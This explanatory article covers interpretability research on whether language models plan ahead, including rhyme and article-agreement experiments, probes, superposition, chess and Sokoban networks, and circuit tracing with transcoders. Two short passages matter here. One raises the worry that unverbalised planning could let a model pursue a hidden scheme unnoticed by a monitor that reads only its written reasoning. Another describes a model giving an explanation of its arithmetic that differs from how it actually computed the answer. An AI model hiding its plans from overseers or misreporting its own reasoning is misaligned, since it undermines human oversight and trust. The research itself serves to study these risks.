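# Why a large model's internal planning is hard to take apart and explain

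## What is an internal planning trace, and in what sense can nobody explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one short piece at a time, and it can select a word well before writing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic, complete a rhyming couplet. They found internal activity representing the final word, "rabbit", before the model wrote any of the second line.

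Other models show signs of this too. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning for rhymes in 23 openly available models, although Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that the Qwen-3 models they studied often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line around it. In every case, the model settles on the rhyme through numbers computed inside the network. Developers can print those numbers but cannot explain what most of them mean.

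Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what such numbers do. Its researchers attribute the difficulty to how models are made. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that humans specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A training procedure adjusts billions of connection strengths until the outputs improve, and no engineer writes the intermediate steps. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

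### From text to the next word

A model's input and output consist of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or marks such as a line break. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, so the vector at the end of a line can receive information from the vector at its beginning. The MLP works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through many neurons, each of which computes one number, and turns the results back into a vector.

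Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to the vector already there, so that for one layer at one position:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the sum at neighbouring layers of several Llama and Qwen models and finds that the two vectors usually point in nearly the same direction. The sum at one layer therefore reveals little about what that layer did, and the vector that the layer added is more informative.

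After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. A single run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The program appends the chosen token to the text and starts another pass, in which attention can still use the vectors at all earlier positions. Information that the network computes at a line break can therefore influence a word at the end of the next line.

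A layer's activations at one position are the numbers it produces there during a pass. The model computes them anew for each prompt, while its parameters, the connection strengths set by training, stay the same.

### The trace and the written reasoning

A planning trace is the record of a model's activations while it works towards a goal or an output that it has not yet stated. The phrase is not an established technical term; researchers more often write of "latent" or "implicit" planning. A trace does not necessarily contain a plan, because a developer can save the activations from any stretch of text, and they may hold a plan, a learned habit or nothing that is relevant to the later output.

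The "thinking" shown by recent chatbots is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as text before it answers or acts. This text is part of the model's output, not its internal trace. Each token in it comes from one forward pass and has a full column of activations behind it, so the trace holds far more than the text does. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning as planning that the model does not verbalise. They worry that such planning could let a model pursue a hidden scheme without alerting a monitor that reads only the text.

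A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 for 36 + 59, and Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation. One path estimated the total as something near 92. A parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit had to be 5, and combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens. This description came after the answer, so it is not a chain of thought in the strict sense. But Lindsey and colleagues offer a general explanation for the mismatch, which is that models learn to give explanations by imitating those in their training data and learn to do sums by a different process, and nothing ensures that the two match.

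David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a model's written reasoning is readable and worth auditing but reveals only part of its thinking. In his view, it reveals less when developers don't train the model to keep the text legible.

### What is missing when every number is on record

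Whoever runs the model can see all of a planning trace. Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download, gives an idea of the size. The model card for a modified version, Hugging Face's *Qwen3 14B Instruct*, lists 14.8 billion parameters and 40 layers, and *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives the width of the residual stream as 5,120. Saving the vector after every layer yields:

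40 × 5,120 = 204,800 numbers per token

For a passage of 1,000 tokens, that comes to about 205 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 410 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. The count leaves out the neurons inside the MLPs and the attention patterns, which researchers can also record. Bau contrasts this with neuroscience, where looking at a handful of neurons can take five years. In his own field, researchers can look at billions of neural signals in minutes, and the work is in making sense of them.

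The arithmetic is also open to inspection, since each activation is computed from earlier ones using known formulas and stored parameters. If a complete causal record counted as an explanation, the trace would be one. Sharkey and colleagues more usefully define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. A recording doesn't meet that standard. It might show that the 3,071st number after layer 22 was 0.84 when the model reached the line break, but not what that value represented or whether the output would have changed had it been zero.

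For most of an internal planning trace, developers cannot explain what the numbers represent, what the model uses them for, or how the steps combine. These are three levels of explanation, and succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Representation concerns the information that a set of activations carries. Researchers commonly test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a coming rhyme, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information that correlates with the property, but it can remain unclear what that information is. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reports one such case, in which probes that might have seemed to detect how a model was reasoning detected the format of the task instead.

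Hanna and Ameisen point out that probes can also decode information that has no effect on what a network writes. Bau accordingly distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, defines a separate term for each. A layer at a given position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at that position than at others. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a run headed for a different rhyme substantially redirects the ending.

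An account of combination has to show how the pieces in use work together between input and output. Lindsey and colleagues compare features, the meaningful units they extract from a model, to the cells of an organism, and warn that identifying them is not enough without knowing how they interact. Their addition example comes close to an explanation at this level, since it shows a rough total and a last digit combining to give the answer. They tested part of this explanation using an academic citation, where the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active as the model predicted a year of publication. When they replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

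The gaps between the levels matter for a plan. Suppose a probe finds the idea of deleting a file in a model's activations while the model works on a server. The idea could reflect an intention to delete the file, a precaution against deleting it, or a passing mention in the instructions. An intervention might show that the idea affects the next command, but showing what produced the idea and what could have stopped it would require an account of how it combines with the rest of the model's computation.

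### Three concepts in two neurons

Neurons in a model are typically polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. This makes it hard to explain a trace in the obvious way, by examining what each neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the more convenient case, in which each neuron in an image classifier would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Biological neurons can also be polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow.

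Elhage and colleagues studied a likely cause, which they named superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction, that is, a pattern of values across several neurons, and if the directions may overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours in two neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
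| Green | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.50 | −0.87 |

Drawn as arrows on a sheet of paper, the three pairs point as far apart as three arrows can. A mixture of colours is represented by the sum of their pairs, so red and green together give (0.50, 0.87).

The value of neuron 1 alone is not enough to tell which colours are present. A value of −0.50 could mean green or blue. Half-strength red with full-strength green gives 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, the same value as when no colour is present, even though neuron 1 is the only neuron that responds to red.

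Reading the two neurons together works much better if the reader knows the three directions. For each direction, the reader multiplies each neuron's value by the matching component of the direction, adds the products to get a score, and discards the score if it is negative. Pure red scores 1 for red and −0.50 for each of the others, which leaves only red. Red with green scores 0.50 for red, 0.50 for green and −1 for the third colour, so red and green remain, but at half their true strength. This distortion, which researchers call interference, comes from the overlap between directions.

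Even this reader fails when too many colours are present at once. Full-strength red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), the same as no colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a dark red and a medium salmon both produce (1/3, 0). If no more than two colours are ever present together, each pair of values has only one possible source. Superposition depends on this property, called sparsity, which requires that only a few of the concepts a network can represent are active at any one time.

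With more dimensions, any two concepts can overlap far less. For *n* directions of unit length in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))). That limit is 0.50 for the three colours and about 0.014 for a million concepts in a residual stream 5,120 wide, though a trained network may not come near it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model in which each concept is either on or off, that the best-spread arrangements let a reader recover every pattern as long as the number of active concepts is at most on the order of √*d*. For a width of 5,120, that is roughly 70, up to a constant factor.

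The proofs assume the directions are known, but a trained model doesn't come with a list of them. A researcher sees only the sums and has to infer from the data how many concepts went into them, which way each one points and how strongly each was active. A planned rhyme word is one modest term in such a sum, along with whatever the network represents about grammar, subject and the length of the line.

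Superposition does not account for every neuron with several meanings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such neurons also appear when concepts are stored in directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Two concepts stored in two neurons as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Some concepts also have a more complicated shape than a single direction, which the colour example cannot show. Studying larger parts of the network does not avoid the problem either. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, also respond to several things.

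Neurons may still be useful. Hanna and Ameisen cite work from November 2025 suggesting that researchers can trace a computation through neurons alone, without first extracting features. This tracing follows a set of neurons through a particular task, but labeling each neuron once and then trying to infer a plan from the labels does not work.

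## What would show that a model planned ahead?

Early studies of planning in language models looked for information about future words in the models' activations. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues trained a probe to predict later tokens from the activations at one token position. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probe could predict tokens four places ahead, though only from some layers. Wilson Wu and colleagues then found little such information in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

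Hanna and Ameisen consider this test too weak. Their counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe could probably predict from its activations that 10 is coming, because 10 follows from 4 by a fixed rule. But the model only has to add two at each step, so it will reach 10 whether or not its activations represented 10 beforehand.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the objection on real models, using a set-up from earlier work that had treated successful probing as a sign of planning. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt then predicted which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe did fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1)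 of 0.6 to 0.7. Next, they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information at that token had determined the animal, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal did not change. The sentences also showed little sign that the model had prepared for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

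A probe can also work out an answer that the model never computed. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, searched a model's activations for the path the model had not chosen in a symbolic puzzle. In one version, anyone who knew the chosen option could find the unchosen answer by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of puzzles in which the choice and the vectors for the candidates stayed the same while the right answer switched. A decoder that uses only the unchanged information must give the same answer to both puzzles, so it can't be right more than half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Sion does not conclude that the model represented no alternatives, since the probe may have missed them.

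### Two definitions

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write a context that the later word fits (backward planning).

A model can represent a later word in advance without using that representation to choose the words before it. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word is "is", which the model would write without knowing the capital.

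Nainani and colleagues give a more mechanical definition. It applies to features, which they extract from the activations with a separately trained network. Take a feature that is active at some position in the text, while the model is predicting the next token *y*ₙ, and let *y*ₘ be a token further on. The feature has to pass two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores for the vocabulary, *y*ₘ is among the top few tokens.
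- **Precursor influence.** The researchers subtract the feature's direction from the residual stream, so that new vector = old vector − α × direction, and let the model write on. The next token changes, at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ changes, and *y*ₘ disappears from the output.

In one of the researchers' cases, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had to write a program that sorts a list of pairs by the second element. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" for the second element. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test. The model's choice of the comma therefore depended on a feature for a digit it would normally write eight tokens later.

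Among 60 coding tasks that the model could solve, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left 36 unclassified. The same model completed the couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned "rabbit". It ended the line with "a crunchy habit". The rhyme is good, but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so a good ending is weak evidence that a model planned it.

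A plan also doesn't guarantee a good ending. Before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a token in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the features for the minus sign made the model produce the correct formula.

The two definitions would disagree in at least three kinds of case. The first is a line whose middle words don't prepare for the planned word but still change when a researcher suppresses it. Such a line can pass the test of Nainani and colleagues, which requires only a change, but it fails Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, which requires the middle words to fit the planned word.

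Researchers also disagree about whether a model is planning when the answer is already in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen use a prompt in which there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and the model has to continue with "is 1". They would count this as planning if a representation of the answer causes the "is". Nainani and colleagues would label it "can't say", because the model might only be attending to the "1" it has just read. They use the same label when suppressing a feature turns the output into nonsense, since damage to the model can look like the loss of a plan.

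In the third case, the planned word comes directly after the next token. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because there are no tokens between the two that could change. This may be a slip in the wording, since they say elsewhere that their criteria cover a distance of one. The exclusion matters because Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence is of this kind.

Neither definition covers how the model arrived at the word, so a model that meets either one may have recalled the word by association without comparing any options. Sion treats the computation that builds a possible future as something to test separately.

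### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave their models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They put a completed example of the same form, about a biologist, before the prompt so that the model would continue with an article and a noun. The natural ending is "an accountant". English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so the right article depends on a noun the model has not written yet. A model planning to write "bookkeeper" should write "a" instead. The prompt doesn't supply the article directly, so a model that reliably writes "an" in such cases must have some information about the noun.

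They tested Qwen-3 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. There were three tasks, each with a function word that has to agree with a later word:

| Task | Prompt and expected ending | Prompts | Success on the rarer form | Effect of changing the planning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is → an accountant | 458 | Recall of "an" above 0.8 at 14B | Large for "an", almost none for "a" |
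| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there → is 1 | 360 | Perfect on "is" from 8B | Large for "is" |
| el / la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es → el pulpo | 411 | Recall of "la" never above 0.6 | Little |

Recall here means how often the model chose a given form when the prompt needed it. It is a better measure than overall accuracy because 353 of the 458 English prompts need "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models, but only the 14B model exceeded 0.8.

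The small models failed even though they had the answer. In the counting task, they got the number right but the verb wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see how the 14B model succeeded. Transcoders are trained substitutes for a model's MLP layers that express the same computation in readable features. On the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. These fed into features that promote "a" or "an", which raised the score of "an".

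The researchers then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model writes "a" by default.

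The boost also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they seem to have the planning mechanism even though they often fail to use it. Far fewer planning features were active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right.

The feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" without any step in which the noun selects the article. The two words often occur together, so the feature's direction might simply overlap with the output direction for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding every other feature at its original value, which left only the direct route to the output. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through features between the planning features and the output.

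A critic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and so hasn't planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models show the same pattern. I find the reply reasonable, but in both examples the model would only have to plan one word ahead.

### Planning a whole line

A couplet is harder to write, because the second line has to make sense for several words and then end in a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write the next line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Given "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit."

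The larger models usually showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were already present. When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features early in the second line, most models produced the rhyme more than two tokens too early.

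Next, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line written under this intervention and the line written without it, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both with the intervention still active. If the model had shaped the line written under the intervention to fit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did so about equally often with both lines.

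The models showed some signs of planning over shorter stretches. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word and seemed to cause the phrase containing it, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued ordinary stories, and the models sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, adapted to it and made sense.

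*What's the plan?* reaches a more favourable conclusion about its 23 models, partly because it uses a less demanding test. After a model had written two lines, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what remained. The model could no longer see which sound to match, so any tendency to rhyme had to come from the wording of the second line. All 23 models produced the right rhyme more often than chance.

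The two results are compatible. A model that prepares only its last few words, as with "in the night", would pass this test because those words are still there when the model fills the gap. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced most of the effect in the examples they examined to two attention heads. These heads carried the rhyme forward and influenced word choice mainly near the end of the line.

*What's the plan?* also reports that all 23 models adjust "a" and "an" to a coming noun, including models far smaller than Qwen-3 14B. The researchers averaged a model's activations over questions with one answer, such as "eye", and over questions with another, such as "heart". They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations at the end of a new question. Both the answer and the article before it shifted. But the difference between the "eye" and "heart" averages could include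 a preference for "an" over "a", which could change the article directly. The experiment had no test like Hanna and Ameisen's direct-effect test, so it is weaker evidence that the coming noun determined the article.

### Where the plan sits

If a model chooses its rhyme before starting the second line, the line break is a natural place to store it. *Where's the Plan?* compares that position with the last word of the first line, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at both positions, and the signal at the line break grew with model size. But in ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

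The researchers then replaced activations. They might take the opening "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and swap in activations from a run in which the line ended with "fear". One model went on to write "and hoped that someone would appear". Each figure below is the share of 100 completions that moved to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at the given position:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
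|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the two columns, the one for the line break is better evidence of planning. Any model that rhymes has to use the last word of the first line, so changing that word would change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned ahead. The line break has no sound of its own, so if altering it changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information there before writing the second line. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did so. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but they did not use it and instead drew on the first line's last word whenever they needed the rhyme.

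In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the vector at the last word changes the rhyme before that point, while replacing the vector at the line break changes it afterward, in up to 63% of completions (at layer 33). The researchers identified five attention heads that copy the information. When they replaced only what these heads copied from the last word to the line break, 57% of completions changed rhyme, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole vector.

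Lindsey and colleagues found candidate rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, and changing them there changed the next line. Gemma-3-27B is similar in this respect, but most open models are not. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* also reports a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, while the largest Llama, about eight times its size, shows none.

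The evidence on Gemma-3-27B comes from five pairs of prompts, and the 63% figure has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The researchers leave open whether the model uses the line break in normal operation or responds to it only when someone has altered it. They changed the rhyming sound, which is a weaker result than changing the choice of a particular word.

### Plans on a board

Planning is easier to look for in games, because a researcher knows beforehand what a plan would consist of. A chess plan is a sequence of moves between 64 squares, and a chess program can calculate the best one. Researchers have no such list of parts for a sentence plan. The rhyme experiments depend on one of the few cases where the position and sound of a future word are predictable.

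Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They switched off the engine's search through possible moves, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass over the board. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It has the same basic design as a language model, but it treats each square of the board as a token.

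The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela foresees the rook move, it might store information about that move at h4.

The chess model's choice of first move depended on information about the third move. Researchers tested this by replacing the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 at the square of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the reduction was 0.55, which would lower it to about 37%. One attention head often carried information from the square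 of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero could cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy when there was a single best line.

This shows that the network looks ahead in some positions, but it explains only part of how. Jenner and colleagues call their account a first step and do not know why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered so much less. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines. The look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead when the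 network chooses a move.

Researchers have made the most progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took apart a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Earlier work had used probes to find the network's plan, but they showed that researchers can read much of it directly from the network's memory. The memory consists of 96 channels, each laid out like the board. Many of these channels correspond to a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will later move that way. For example, a row of high values in the "right" channel is a planned path.

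The connections between channels show how the network builds the path. It starts at the boxes and targets and extends the path one square at a time from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension and can spread back along the path to erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

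The researchers tested this account in several ways. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. In 88.1% of cases, rewriting the box and agent channels made the network take a different move that the researchers had chosen. They also improved the network by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40 by 40 level.

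No study of a language model has yet explained a plan this fully. Taufeeque and colleagues still claim only to have "partially" reverse-engineered the network, and they found no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels.

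## How do researchers break one planned answer into features and trace it?

Circuit tracing starts from one token that a model wrote in response to a prompt and works backwards to the features that led to it. A team at Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, and the second paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and its couplet about a rabbit. The researchers train a readable substitute for part of the model, fit it to a single prompt, and calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. They then cut the result down until a person can follow it, and test it on the original model.

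### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The MLPs are hard to trace. Their neurons are polysemantic, and because an MLP is nonlinear, its output doesn't split neatly into a share for each input. A transcoder avoids both problems by imitating the MLP through a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Hanna and Ameisen used one for each layer of their Qwen-3 models. Each works in two steps:

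z = f(Ex + b₁)

ŷ = Dz + b₂

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, z is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP's true output, y. Training sets the matrices E (the encoder) and D (the decoder) and the vectors b₁ and b₂. The function f turns negative values into zeros. Each feature has one row in E, which determines what activates it, and one column in D, which is the direction it adds to the residual stream when it is active. In Qwen-3 14B, x has 5,120 numbers and z has 163,840, 32 times as many, so concepts have much less need to share a number.

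The language model itself stays unchanged while the transcoder trains. A typical training loss is

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises a poor imitation of the MLP. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Raising the constant λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the imitation less accurate. Nothing in the loss rewards a feature for making sense to a person, so researchers rely on the observation that sparse features often do.

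For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total. A feature in this version still takes its input from one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The approximation for layer k adds up contributions from all the features at or before it:

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) z(1) + D(2→k) z(2) + … + D(k→k) z(k)

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is λ times the sum, over all features, of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ), where c is a constant, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ joins everything that feature i can add to later layers into one vector. The tanh function rises quickly and levels off near 1, so strengthening a feature that is already clearly active adds little to the penalty. The penalty therefore depends mostly on how many features are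 active.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations. Models often amplify the same information over many layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But if the original model does pass the information along step by step, the shorter path omits those steps.

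### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Its small errors build up from layer to layer. In tests on an 18-layer research model, its top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, corrected only for the prompt they are studying. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation. These differences appear in the final diagram as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also record the attention pattern and normalisation from the original model's run and hold them fixed. The attention pattern sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, and normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it.

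Fixing both removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features. The input to a feature's activation function is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and the researchers can calculate each one.

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

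### The weight of one connection

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and the scores of likely output tokens. An edge between two nodes stands for a direct effect, meaning one that doesn't pass through any other feature. For an edge from a source feature to a target feature,

edge weight = a × w

where a is the source's activation on this prompt and w is its effect on the target per unit of activation. To find w, the researchers take the vector that the source adds to the residual stream and carry it along every direct route to the target. It can stay at the same token position, or attention heads can move it to a later one. They then multiply the result, component by component, with the target's row in the encoder and add up the products.

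This example uses invented numbers and a residual stream only two numbers wide. The source feature responds to the final "it" of a line of verse and has an activation of 3. The target feature represents rhymes with "it" and is active at the line break that follows.

1. Per unit of activation, the source adds (1, 2) at its own position.
2. One attention head connects the two positions. It doubles the first number and leaves the second alone, which gives (2, 2). The attention weight from the line break back to "it" is 0.5, so (1, 1) arrives.
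3. The target's encoder row is (0.6, 0.2), so w = 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.
4. The edge weight is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

Suppose two other nodes also feed the target, with edge weights of 0.9 and −0.3, bringing its total input to 3.0. Cross-layer transcoders use an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets lower values to zero. With a threshold of 1, the rhyme feature is active at 3.0. Without the source, its input would be 0.6 and it would be inactive.

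A cross-layer feature adds a vector at several layers, so its edge weight is a sum over those layers. A single backward pass through the network gives all the edges that lead into one node. Some earlier methods switched off one feature at a time and reran the model each time, which is slow even for small models, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

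About a hundred features are active at each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output. They ignore the edges' signs and scale the edges into each node so that their shares add up to 1. In the example, the "it" feature's share is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.9 + 0.3), or two-thirds. If the rhyme feature supplied half of the input to the output score, the path from the "it" feature through the rhyme feature would count for 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

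Two nodes can be connected by many paths of different lengths. If A is the table of all these shares, the total influence over every path is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They call the choice of thresholds arbitrary, and it matters for what a reader sees. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and the default left 55.

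People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which tokens it makes more likely. These labels can be wrong, even for arithmetic. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from text examples alone, they mistook an "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of inputs to test for features about rhyme or meaning.

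Researchers also group features by hand into "supernodes". In one test, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features that respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation were active on that word. For the acronym, it only matters that the word starts with D, so the researchers merged all three. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none was good enough.

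Hanna and Ameisen relied less on judgement in their experiments with "a" and "an". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts. The rule picked out features similar to those they had found by hand.

### Testing the graph on the original model

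An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which might reach the right output through different steps than the model it imitates. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku and test it by intervening on Haiku itself.

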